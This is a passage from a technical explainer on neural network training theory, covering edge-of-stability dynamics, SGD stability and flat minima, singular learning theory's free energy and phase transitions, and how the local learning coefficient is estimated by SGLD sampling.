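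The toy run ended at a sharpness of 12.8, well below the limit of 20, because the gradient is zero at zero loss, so ordinary descent stops there and does not raise the sharpness again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that two-layer networks and matrix factorisation, of which abx is the smallest case, often end with a sharpness further from 2/η than deep networks do. The two-parameter example therefore illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to the final sharpness of a deep network.

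Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge closely follows a path that lowers the loss while keeping S ≤ 2/η, with fast oscillations around that path. Their equations predicted the loss and the sharpness accurately in small networks, including a two-layer transformer. The proof assumes progressive sharpening instead of explaining it, covers a limited number of steps, and allows only one unstable direction at a time. In practice, several eigenvalues reach the limit one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), by Cohen, Damian and colleagues, develops the idea of averaging out the oscillation and describes the smoothed path with a differential equation.

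### What random batches change

The results above are all for full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues report that with SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both tend to lower it.

A minimum can be stable under the average curvature of the data but unstable for particular batches. Wu, Ma and E proposed in 2018 judging the stability of SGD by averaging over the random choice of batch. Suppose the network fits every example exactly, and that along some direction half the examples have curvature 0 and the other half 30. The average curvature is 15, so full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5 at each step and converges. At the same learning rate, SGD with one example per batch multiplies it by 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average squared displacement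 then grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step, so SGD moves away from the minimum.

In general, if the average curvature is h, its variance across examples is s², and each batch contains B examples drawn independently, the average squared error shrinks only if

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B < 1

With very large batches, the second term vanishes and the condition reduces to h < 2/η. In the small case, s² is 225, so SGD needs at least four examples per batch to stay at the minimum. SGD therefore avoids minima where the curvature varies greatly between examples, even when the average curvature is low.

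Stability also limits how abruptly a network responds to its inputs, a connection that Tuci and colleagues credit to Ma and Ying (2021). The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, so a small change to W and a small change to x have related effects on everything after it. For a single output f, the chain rule gives

‖∂f/∂x‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∂f/∂W‖ / ‖x‖

When a network fits its data exactly under squared error, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output f with respect to all the weights. A small trace therefore keeps ∂f/∂W small at typical training inputs. The output must then change slowly around those inputs, as long as W is not large and the inputs are not close to zero. This argument doesn't cover inputs far from the training data.

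The limit that Liang and colleagues put on the total weight of a two-layer ReLU network's units, with rarely active units counting for less, constrains the whole function. When the sharpness is at most 2/η, this weighted total is at most

1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

where R is the length of the longest input and L is the training loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and zero loss, the limit is 9.5. It is a real restriction on units that respond to much of the data. But a unit that responds to one example in a thousand counts for so little that its actual weight could be in the millions. The network can be smooth where data are plentiful and bend sharply where they are sparse.

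### Whether SGD seeks flat minima

The stability condition rules out minima that are too sharp, but it doesn't favour the flattest of those that remain. It therefore supports only part of what researchers often say, that SGD seeks flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) examines the rest of the claim in an exactly solvable model, a linear network of any depth trained on noisy labels. This network has many equally good solutions, including arbitrarily sharp ones.

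They start from an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it were minimising

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the gradient on a batch)

The gradient over all the data is zero at a minimum of L, but label noise keeps the gradients on individual batches nonzero. Among equally good solutions, SGD should therefore drift to the one where batch gradients fluctuate least.

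In the two-parameter example, that solution is also the flattest. If the correct answer for input 1 is randomly 1 + s or 1 − s, then at any point where ab = 1 the gradient on one example has squared length s²(a² + b²), which is s² times the sharpness. SGD therefore drifts along the curve towards (1, 1).

When a network has more than one output, the solution that minimizes the fluctuation can differ from the one that minimizes the curvature. Suppose a two-layer network is trained to copy two independent inputs of unit variance to two outputs, and the noise in the second output is a tenth of the size of the noise in the first. The flattest solution, measured by the trace of the Hessian, has a trace of 8, while Xu and colleagues' formula gives 18.7 for the solution that SGD selects. A large second-layer weight on the less noisy output adds as much curvature as one on the noisier output, but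 it passes back much less noise, so it can grow even as SGD reduces the fluctuation. In very deep networks of this kind with strongly unequal noise, the excess is roughly the ratio between the two noise levels. SGD selects the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between them.

Xu and colleagues found that more uneven label noise also gives sharper solutions in non-linear networks, including transformers, with both squared error and cross-entropy. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it.

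They conjecture that this could explain sharpening in language models, where the next word is sometimes almost certain and sometimes one of many plausible options. Their model solves for the minimum of the modified loss and does not follow training step by step. It also assumes a small learning rate and fairly stable training, so it cannot describe the edge of stability. With large learning rates, the limit on curvature may well suppress the drift towards sharper solutions. Still, the general claim that SGD moves towards flatter solutions is wrong in this model, and the best-known calculations supporting it all concern networks with a single output.

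Training with a large, constant learning rate may not end at a single minimum. In the bounded set that Tuci and colleagues study, two runs that start almost together can move far apart. For gradient descent at a single point, the largest of their measures of expansion is the logarithm of the biggest factor |1 − ηh|. It is positive when errors grow in some direction, as they do just beyond the edge. Errors can grow in a few directions while shrinking in many others, so the set that training keeps visiting can have a much lower dimension than the full parameter space. Tuci and colleagues argue that their bound on the generalisation gap depends on this lower dimension instead of the number of parameters.

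### Rarely trained behaviour

Sharpness measures the curvature of the average loss, so it can be low even when the loss on a few examples is sharply curved. Suppose a direction in parameter space affects the network's output on only a fraction p of the training data, and the loss on each of those examples has curvature h in that direction. The average curvature is then ph, so full-batch gradient descent can stay at the minimum as long as h is below 2/(ηp). With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit on h is 20,000 for a direction that changes behaviour on one example in a thousand, compared with 20 for a direction that affects every example.

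Small batches tighten this limit considerably, since a batch that happens to include a rare example feels much more of its curvature. The condition for SGD becomes

h < 2 / (η(p + (1 − p)/B))

which gives about 1,800 for batches of 100 and 20 for batches of one. These figures assume that the network fits every example and that the rare examples all have the same curvature. They also describe an average over many possible runs. If training meets some kind of example only a handful of times, the average says little about what any single run will do.

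So stability does not rule out a network that almost always behaves one way but changes abruptly on a rare cue, and with large batches it hardly discourages such a network. But Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that a rare group of examples can still be important to training.

Kwag and colleagues trained small networks by full-batch gradient descent to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical ones, ones close to the boundary between the classes, ones with flipped labels, and ones they had altered to be far from the opposite class. When a run reached the edge of stability, they split it into two copies and halved the learning rate in one. This doubled that copy's sharpness limit, so it was away from the edge until its sharpness rose to the new limit. They compared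 the copies at equal values of learning rate times steps, to account for the slower copy's smaller steps.

With squared error, the copy at the edge reached a lower loss on altered and mislabelled images, and a higher loss on typical and boundary images. Self-stabilisation may explain why staying at the edge moved learning from some examples to others. It adds a drift towards lower sharpness, which helps a group of images when the changes that reduce sharpness also reduce that group's loss.

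A group of examples gained only if they pulled the weights in a common direction that matched the sharpest direction of the landscape, and only if that pull lasted. When Kwag and colleagues moved the altered images equally far but in random directions, the advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradient on an example fades once the network classifies it confidently, so only the mislabelled images gained, because the network kept getting them wrong. Here the edge of stability helped the network fit false labels, which counts against the hope that stability would clean up bad data.

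It is unclear how widely the effect holds. On another image collection it held with two or three classes, but with five or ten every group did better away from the edge, probably because several sharp directions then compete. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible next words, so an effect that disappears by five classes may not matter there, at least in this form. In results from a single random seed, Kwag and colleagues also saw signs that staying at the edge changes how networks handle unusual or deliberately disturbed inputs, for better or worse depending on which group dominates the sharpest direction.

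Behaviour on inputs that never appear in training does not affect the training loss, so it does not affect the curvature either. In the network with two weights side by side, gradient descent can stay at either (1, 0) or (0, 1) at any learning rate below 1, although the two solutions rely on different inputs. Stability also depends on the learning rate of the particular training run. A solution near (5, 0.2) is stable at a learning rate of 0.05 and unstable at 0.1, so later training with larger steps could move a model away from it, even on the same data.

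## How singular learning theory weighs loss against complexity

Sharpness depends only on the steepest direction at a solution. A trained network also has many directions with almost no curvature, and the more it has, the more nearby parameter settings fit the data about as well. Singular learning theory (SLT) measures this abundance, called degeneracy. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed SLT over about twenty years as a theory of Bayesian statistics. Its central formula approximates the posterior weight of a region of parameters from the region's loss and degeneracy. The formula does not describe gradient descent.

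### Why the classical theory fails

SLT treats a network as a statistical model, in which each parameter setting w gives a probability p(x|w) to each possible observation x. Squared error fits this description if the correct answers are treated as the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Let L(w) be the average of −log p(x|w) over the distribution that the data come from, and Lₙ(w) the average over the n training examples. (All logarithms here are natural.) The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where w₀ is a setting that minimises L(w). If the network can match the true distribution exactly, the problem is *realisable*, and K(w) is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

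In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician explains that classical statistics relies on two conditions that neural networks violate. Different parameters must give different distributions, and any small change to the parameters must change the distribution at a non-zero rate. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which records these rates, has no zero eigenvalues, so it is invertible.

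Under both conditions, the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian around w₀. Its width is 1/√(nh) in a direction where the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue h. Multiplying the widths in all d directions gives a volume proportional to n^(−d/2)/√D, where D is the matrix's determinant. The negative logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n plus a constant. The (d/2) log n term is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models.

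The calculation fails for the network f(x) = abx. With input 1 and noise of variance 1, the Fisher matrix on the curve ab = 1 equals the Hessian. Its determinant is zero, so the classical formula divides by zero, and the Gaussian would be infinitely wide along the curve. Counting parameters also overstates the network's complexity, because it has two weights but only their product affects the output.

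We can replace a and b with the single number c = ab to remove the redundancy, which works well near c = 1 but not near c = 0. If the correct answer is always 0, the solutions form the two axes a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At (1, 0) we can change a freely but not b. At the origin we can change either weight, but not both at once. A prior spread evenly over a and b then becomes a prior on c whose density is infinite at c = 0, so the degeneracy has moved into the prior. The replacement works even less well in larger models. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that merging all parameters that compute the same function generally produces a space with infinite dimension near a singularity.

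### Measuring degeneracy by volume

SLT replaces the Gaussian with a direct measurement of volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose excess loss K is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as we demand a better fit, so near-optimal parameters are plentiful.

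The simplest case is a bowl, K = w₁² + … + w_d². The parameters with K ≤ ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Making the bowl sharper shrinks the ball, which reduces c but does not change λ.

For K = w⁴, the condition K ≤ ε holds for w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks this interval by a factor of 10, while the interval for w² would shrink by a factor of 100. The minimum is still a single point, so degeneracy doesn't require a line of solutions.

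The excess loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero along the curve ab = 1. For a given a, it stays below ε while b varies over an interval of length 2√(2ε)/a. The part of the valley between a₁ and a₂ therefore has area 2√(2ε) · log(a₂/a₁), which is proportional to √ε for any a₁ and a₂. So λ = 1/2 at every point of the curve, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The valley is about seven times wider at the first point than at the second, but this affects only the constant c.

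The learning coefficient therefore avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection that rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as we like. Watanabe proves that λ and m stay the same under a smooth change of coordinates, provided the prior is transformed too. The valley's infinite length does not matter either, because the prior has a total probability of 1. But the same invariance limits what we can learn about behaviour from λ. In the network with two weights side by side, where any w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits, λ is also 1/2 at every solution, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which rely on different inputs.

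The crossing axes are the first case with a multiplicity above 1. Take K = a²b² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The region where K ≤ ε has area

2√ε · log(1/ε) + 4√ε

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin. Levine uses this example to show how much room a singularity creates. At ε = 0.0001, the region covers about 5.6 per cent of the square, against about 0.008 per cent for the bowl a² + b². Elsewhere on the axes λ is also 1/2, but m is 1, so the extra logarithm comes from the crossing.

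For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry by Heisuke Hironaka. It guarantees that there are new coordinates u in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)…, and the volume element multiplied by the prior is proportional to another product, |u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…|. Each coordinate then gives a candidate value (h + 1)/2k. The smallest candidate is λ, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is the number of coordinates that give this value. The loss a²b² already has the required form, and both coordinates give 1/2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and adds a factor of |u| to the volume element, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1, which is the expected d/2.

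The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent for a small neighbourhood of one solution w*, with excess loss measured from L(w*). The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its optimal parameters. Murfet gave Filan a useful approximation. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of eight squares in a space of ten parameters, two directions are free and the LLC is 8/2 = 4. Twice the LLC can therefore be read as an effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number. For a loss of w⁴, it is 1/2.

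### The free energy formula

The free energy of a model is

Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior. The integral is the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means that the model as a whole predicted the data well.

A rough calculation shows how λ enters. Compared with the best parameters, a setting with excess loss K has its weight in the integral reduced by about e^(−nK). This factor is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n and negligible when K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n), the prior volume of parameters within 1/n of the best loss. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

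Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

The rough calculation ignores the difference between the average loss and the loss on a particular sample. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) proves that this difference affects only the bounded term. On a sample of n examples, chance shifts the excess loss by order √(K/n). In the region that matters, K is about 1/n, so the shift is also about 1/n, and multiplying it by n gives a term of order 1.

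For a bowl-shaped minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the BIC. For the network abx with a million examples, the classical penalty is log n, or about 13.8, but the correct penalty is half that, about 6.9. Ignoring constants, the classical formula therefore underestimates the integral by a factor of about a thousand.

The free energy also determines how well the posterior predicts new data. The probability of the next example, given the first n, is the ratio of two successive integrals, so the expected loss on it is the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1. The term λ log n increases by about λ/n. In the realisable case, the expected generalisation error is therefore

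E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n

where Gₙ is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction averaged over the posterior. A model with λ = 500 and 100,000 examples has an expected error of about 0.005.

This result applies to an average over the posterior, whereas training returns a single network. Watanabe derives a different error for the single best-fitting parameter setting, which depends on the largest random fluctuation among all the optimal parameters. Having more optimal parameters can make this maximum larger, so the degeneracy that helps Bayesian prediction can hurt a best fit. λ also doesn't determine the gap between training and test loss, the kind of quantity that Jiang and colleagues tried to predict. That gap is about 2ν/n, where the singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log-probability of a training example varies across the posterior. In classical models that match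 the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, but they can differ in singular models.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The function e^(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at zero. It is so flat there that V(ε) shrinks like 1/√(log 1/ε), which is slower than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. ReLU networks have kinks, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

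The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive words in a document are not independent, but the assumption is closer to true when each example is a whole document.

The prior must be positive at the best parameters, and the parameters must lie in a bounded set. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) allows priors that vanish at some points, but a vanishing prior can raise λ. If K = w² and the prior is proportional to w² near w = 0, then V(ε) is proportional to ε^(3/2), so λ is 3/2 instead of 1/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for avoiding subjective judgements, is zero at singularities. Watanabe reports that λ is then at least d/2, which removes the advantage of degeneracy.

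The most technical assumption is the variance condition. It concerns the logarithm of p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), which compares a parameter w with w₀ on a single example x. The average of this quantity is K(w), and the condition requires the average of its square to be at most a constant times K(w). Since K(w) is zero at every optimal parameter, all optimal parameters must assign the same probability to each example.

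The condition can fail for a fair coin if the model only allows a probability of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are then both optimal, but each toss favours one over the other by 0.405 in log-likelihood. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the two log-likelihoods differ by about 40. Since log n is only 9.2, this chance difference outweighs the effect of any modest difference in λ.

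Watanabe shows that the condition holds when the problem is realisable or when the classical conditions hold. Otherwise, it can fail. A language model is singular and almost certainly cannot match the true distribution of text exactly, so we cannot assume the condition holds in the application that matters most for alignment.

Finally, the formula describes the limit as n goes to infinity for a fixed model. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the formula gives no explicit control of the bounded term at finite n, so it develops non-asymptotic results. Watanabe also remarks that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

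The limit can arrive slowly. Suppose a weight w affects only one example in a million, where it adds ½w² to the loss. The average excess loss K is then ½w²/1,000,000, which is quadratic in w, so this direction adds 1/2 to λ. But if w lies between −1 and 1, the total excess loss nK stays below ½ until n reaches a million. With fewer examples, the data barely constrain w. The theoretical λ therefore includes rare behaviour that a dataset of realistic size may not determine.

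### Choosing between two regions

The free energy formula can compare regions of one network's parameter space as well as different models. When the space is divided into regions, each has its own lowest loss and its own λ. The integral over the whole space is the sum of the integrals over the regions, so a region with free energy F has posterior probability proportional to e^(−F). A difference of 10 in free energy means odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the region with the lowest free energy usually has nearly all the probability.

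Let region A be simpler and region B more accurate. Write ΔL for the amount by which A's loss exceeds B's, and Δλ for the amount by which B's learning coefficient exceeds A's. Leaving out the smaller terms, the difference in free energy is

F_A − F_B ≈ n·ΔL − Δλ·log n

Region A therefore has more posterior probability as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

The penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n, so more data must eventually favour the more accurate region. This shift from simple to accurate solutions is called internal model selection. An argument that training can favour a simpler, misaligned solution relies on the same inequality.

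With a loss gap of 0.001 and a gap of 5 in λ, the right-hand side is 5,000 and the switch comes near n = 54,500:

| Examples, n | Cost of A's worse fit, 0.001n | Cost of B's complexity, 5 log n | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20.0 | 49.5 | A |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | B |

Watanabe warns that the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one that generalises best. If we use only the posterior within each region, the expected loss on new data is the region's lowest loss plus λ/n. In this example, region B predicts better once 5/n is below 0.001, which happens when n exceeds 5,000. Between 5,000 and 54,500 examples, the posterior favours A even though B would predict new examples better. The free energy adds up the losses from predicting every example in turn, starting with the first, so B's total still includes its poor early predictions.

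The figure of 54,500 omits terms that can change it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the prior enters the free energy only through terms of constant order, but that these can matter when n is small. Curvature also enters through terms of constant order, adding half the logarithm of each non-zero eigenvalue. If B is fifty times as steep as A in five directions, its free energy is higher by about 10, and the switch moves to about 65,500.

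Chance also affects when the switch happens. Even if B matches the truth exactly, a loss gap of 0.001 implies that the two solutions' losses on a single example differ with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Over 54,500 examples, the standard deviation of the total difference is about 10, so two datasets from the same source could easily switch more than 10,000 examples apart.

If two regions have equal loss, the odds favor the one with the smaller λ and grow in proportion to n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With a difference of 1/2 and a million examples, the odds are about a thousand to one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses this result to compare basins that all have nearly zero training loss.

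### What "phase transition" means

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a material as some condition varies smoothly, as when water freezes. In SLT, a phase is a region of parameter space, and the condition that varies is usually the number of examples. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses "Bayesian phase transition" to mean a jump of the posterior from one region to another at a critical sample size. Each sample size has its own posterior, and the transition is a difference between the posteriors below and above the critical size, so no network has to move between the regions.

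The jump is abrupt only relative to the size of the dataset. In the worked example, the odds go from 100:1 in favour of A to 100:1 in favour of B over roughly 10,000 additional examples. The jump also differs from a sudden drop in loss during training, which happens as the number of steps grows on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues distinguish sample size from training time.

The asymptotic formula alone does not guarantee that such transitions occur in practice. Murfet told Filan that the unknown lower-order terms could prevent them even in toy systems, and that before testing the prediction he and his colleagues had doubts about it themselves. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its notable solutions place the features at the corners of regular polygons:

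| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, one feature unused | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Variant of the pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three previously free parameters, two weights and a bias, so the LLC rises by 3/2. The theory predicts pentagons at small n and hexagons at large n. The variant is as complex as the hexagon and less accurate, so to leading order it is never the best of the three. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different values of n and confirmed that the main predicted transition occurs. This is good evidence for the Bayesian theory in a case where they could calculate the coefficients exactly, though the network is tiny.

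Transitions can also reduce complexity. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes "Type-B" transitions between regions with the same lowest loss, in which the LLC falls but lower-order terms get worse. Suppose one region has a λ smaller by 1, but its constant terms are worse by 10, perhaps because the prior gives it little probability. That region becomes favoured once log n exceeds 10, at about 22,000 examples.

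Watanabe considers these jumps a problem for AI alignment because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. If the posterior moves to a different region as the data grow, checks on the earlier solution may not apply to the later one.

### Exact values for small networks

Calculating λ exactly requires resolving the singularities of the loss, which mathematicians have done only for a limited set of models. Miki Aoyagi found many of the known values of λ for neural networks. She and Watanabe calculated it for two-layer linear networks in 2005, and she later extended the result to linear networks of any depth. In linear networks, λ stays bounded as the depth increases, although the number of parameters keeps growing. She has also calculated λ for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

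For other networks with one hidden layer, upper bounds are easier to find. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, derived a formula for many points where the set of solutions is smooth. Because λ for the whole model is the smallest local value, any local value is an upper bound on it, but these bounds were sometimes far too high. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, therefore bounds the LLC at a class of singular points. ("Three-layer" here counts the input and output as layers.)

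Take a network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units, each computing aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx), and let the correct answer always be 0. Every coefficient in the Taylor series of the network's output then has to vanish. The new bound on λ comes from counting these coefficients, starting with the lowest power of x, until the powers add up to the number of input weights, which is 100. Since tanh has only odd powers, with one coefficient for each, the count reaches ten, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. The bound is half this count, which is 5. The higher powers add nothing because they are already tiny when the input weights are small.

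The network has 200 weights, so the classical value would be 100, twenty times as high. Kurumadani finds that the bound agrees with the exact values known from earlier work for networks with one input. The bound can be higher than the true value for networks with two or more inputs.

A network whose task needs all its units can be much less degenerate. Cullen and colleagues study networks whose hidden units square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and H hidden units, a typical solution has λ = H(d + p − 1)/2, as long as H is not too large. For ten inputs, five outputs and three hidden units, this gives 21, against a classical value of 22.5. The only reduction is 1/2 per hidden unit, from the freedom to scale a unit's input weights up and its output weights down. In the tanh network, most of the reduction comes instead from units that the task doesn't need. The learning coefficient therefore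 depends on the data as well as the architecture. Exact values aren't known for networks like those behind current language models, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameters around a trained solution.

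## Measuring the local learning coefficient in trained networks

The LLC describes how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance goes to zero. Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, but it also determines how much the loss rises, on average, at parameters drawn at random from near the solution. They can measure that rise with ordinary training tools. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to build what is now the standard estimator.

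### How the estimator works

Let K be the excess loss of a parameter setting near the trained parameters, and suppose that the volume of nearby settings with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ. Suppose we also sample these settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβK), where n is the number of training examples and β is a positive constant. Settings with higher loss take up more volume but are individually less likely. Together, these effects give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average by nβ gives λ.

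In the two-parameter example, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so the average rise in loss should be about 0.000007 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The loss rises more steeply away from the curve at (10, 0.1), but the random parameters also stay closer to the curve there, and these two effects cancel.

Lau and colleagues' procedure is as follows:

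1. Take the trained parameters w* and record their loss, L(w*).
2. Choose a strength γ for a penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², that discourages the sampler from leaving w*. The LLC describes a single solution, and without the penalty the sampler could drift into another one.
3. Starting from w*, take many steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Each step is w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise, where L_B is the loss on a random batch and s is the step size. The noise is Gaussian, with variance s for each parameter.
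4. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Compute the estimate, nβ × (average loss − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step. With the right amount of noise and small enough steps, SGLD should sample parameters approximately from the target distribution.

Setting β to 1/log n spreads the samples more widely than the ordinary Bayesian posterior, where β is 1. Watanabe showed in 2013 that with β = 1/log n the average of nL equals the free energy to leading order, nL(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n gives λ. The random error from using one particular dataset shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so squaring the number of examples reduces it by about 30 per cent. Watanabe's proof assumes a bounded set of parameters. Lau and colleagues replace the boundary with a soft penalty and only conjecture that this leaves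 the answer unchanged for suitable values of γ.

### Choosing the settings

The result depends on settings that the theory doesn't fix. Lau and colleagues give advice on choosing them, as does *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, s | The samples don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high, or the run diverges |
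| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The extra steps waste computation |
| Penalty strength, γ | The sampler can escape to a better solution | The penalty overwhelms the data, and the estimate stops reflecting the landscape |
| Weight on the data, nβ | The samples lie too far out to reflect the limit of small tolerance | The sampler needs smaller steps and longer runs |

In a direction with curvature h, each step of size s multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − c, where c = snβh/2, ignoring the noise and the penalty. As in gradient descent, the run diverges if c exceeds 2. With a million examples, s must therefore be below about 0.00003 at (1, 1) and below about 0.0000006 at (10, 0.1). Even a stable run can be inaccurate, because the direction adds 1/(2 − c) to the estimate instead of the correct 1/2. When c is 1, this is twice the right amount.

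If c is very small for a direction, the sampler spreads out slowly along it. With c = 0.001, a direction has reached only a third of its proper contribution after 200 steps. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the shallowest determines how many steps the sampler needs. In a network whose curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, the sampler needs thousands of steps.

Lau and colleagues recommend plotting the loss during sampling and discarding the samples drawn before it levels off. Even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. They also calculate how likely each step would be to pass the test used in an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects steps depending on their numerical error. They don't reject any steps, but they aim for an average acceptance probability of 0.9 to 0.95. A much lower value suggests the steps are too large.

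The penalty reduces the contribution of shallow directions. With small steps, a direction of curvature h adds ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when sampling runs go wrong. Hoogland and colleagues used a γ of at least 100 for their language model. They also calculated nβ from the batch size of 100 instead of the dataset size, because a larger nβ would have required smaller steps and longer runs. This gives an nβ of about 22. With these settings, a direction needs a curvature of nearly 5 to contribute even half of what it should. Most directions in a trained network are probably much flatter than that, so these estimates may reflect the number of steep directions more than the exponent in the theory. They can still be useful for comparing stages of training.

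### Negative estimates

The LLC can't be negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the average loss during sampling is below L(w*). This can happen because w* is not a minimum, or because the sampler has moved from a minimum to a lower one nearby. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger penalty make this less likely, but each limits how much of the landscape the sampler covers.

Suppose the loss at w* still slopes downhill at a rate g in some direction with no curvature. The sampler then settles where the slope balances the penalty, and the estimate falls by (nβg)²/γ. Lowering nβ from 72,000 to 22 cuts this error by a factor of about ten million, and raising γ from 1 to 100 cuts it by another factor of 100. This probably helps explain why Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training, even though the parameters were usually not at a minimum. But the LLC is defined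 only at minima, so it's unclear what those estimates measure. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current parameters, but they leave the question open.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of learning coefficient estimates, because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact values. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices, with no non-linear step. If a network has ten matrices of 100 by 100, all of full rank, only the 10,000 entries of their product affect the output, and the learning coefficient λ is 5,000. The classical value, half the number of weights, would be 50,000.

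Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 such networks, with about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. They sampled for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and used only the last tenth of each run. The estimates agreed well with the known values, both at the exact solution and at solutions found by SGD. Some runs diverged, and each size class needed its own settings.

The test was favourable to the estimator in some ways, because the networks could match the data exactly and the data had almost no noise. The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas Lau and colleagues measured the LLC at one solution chosen at random. They expected the two values to be similar but had no proof.

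*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why no existing theorem guarantees these results. Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly far from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more matrices. Earlier work proves that the full-data version of the sampler can diverge on such losses. Yet sampling near a solution works well in practice, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining this as an open theoretical problem.

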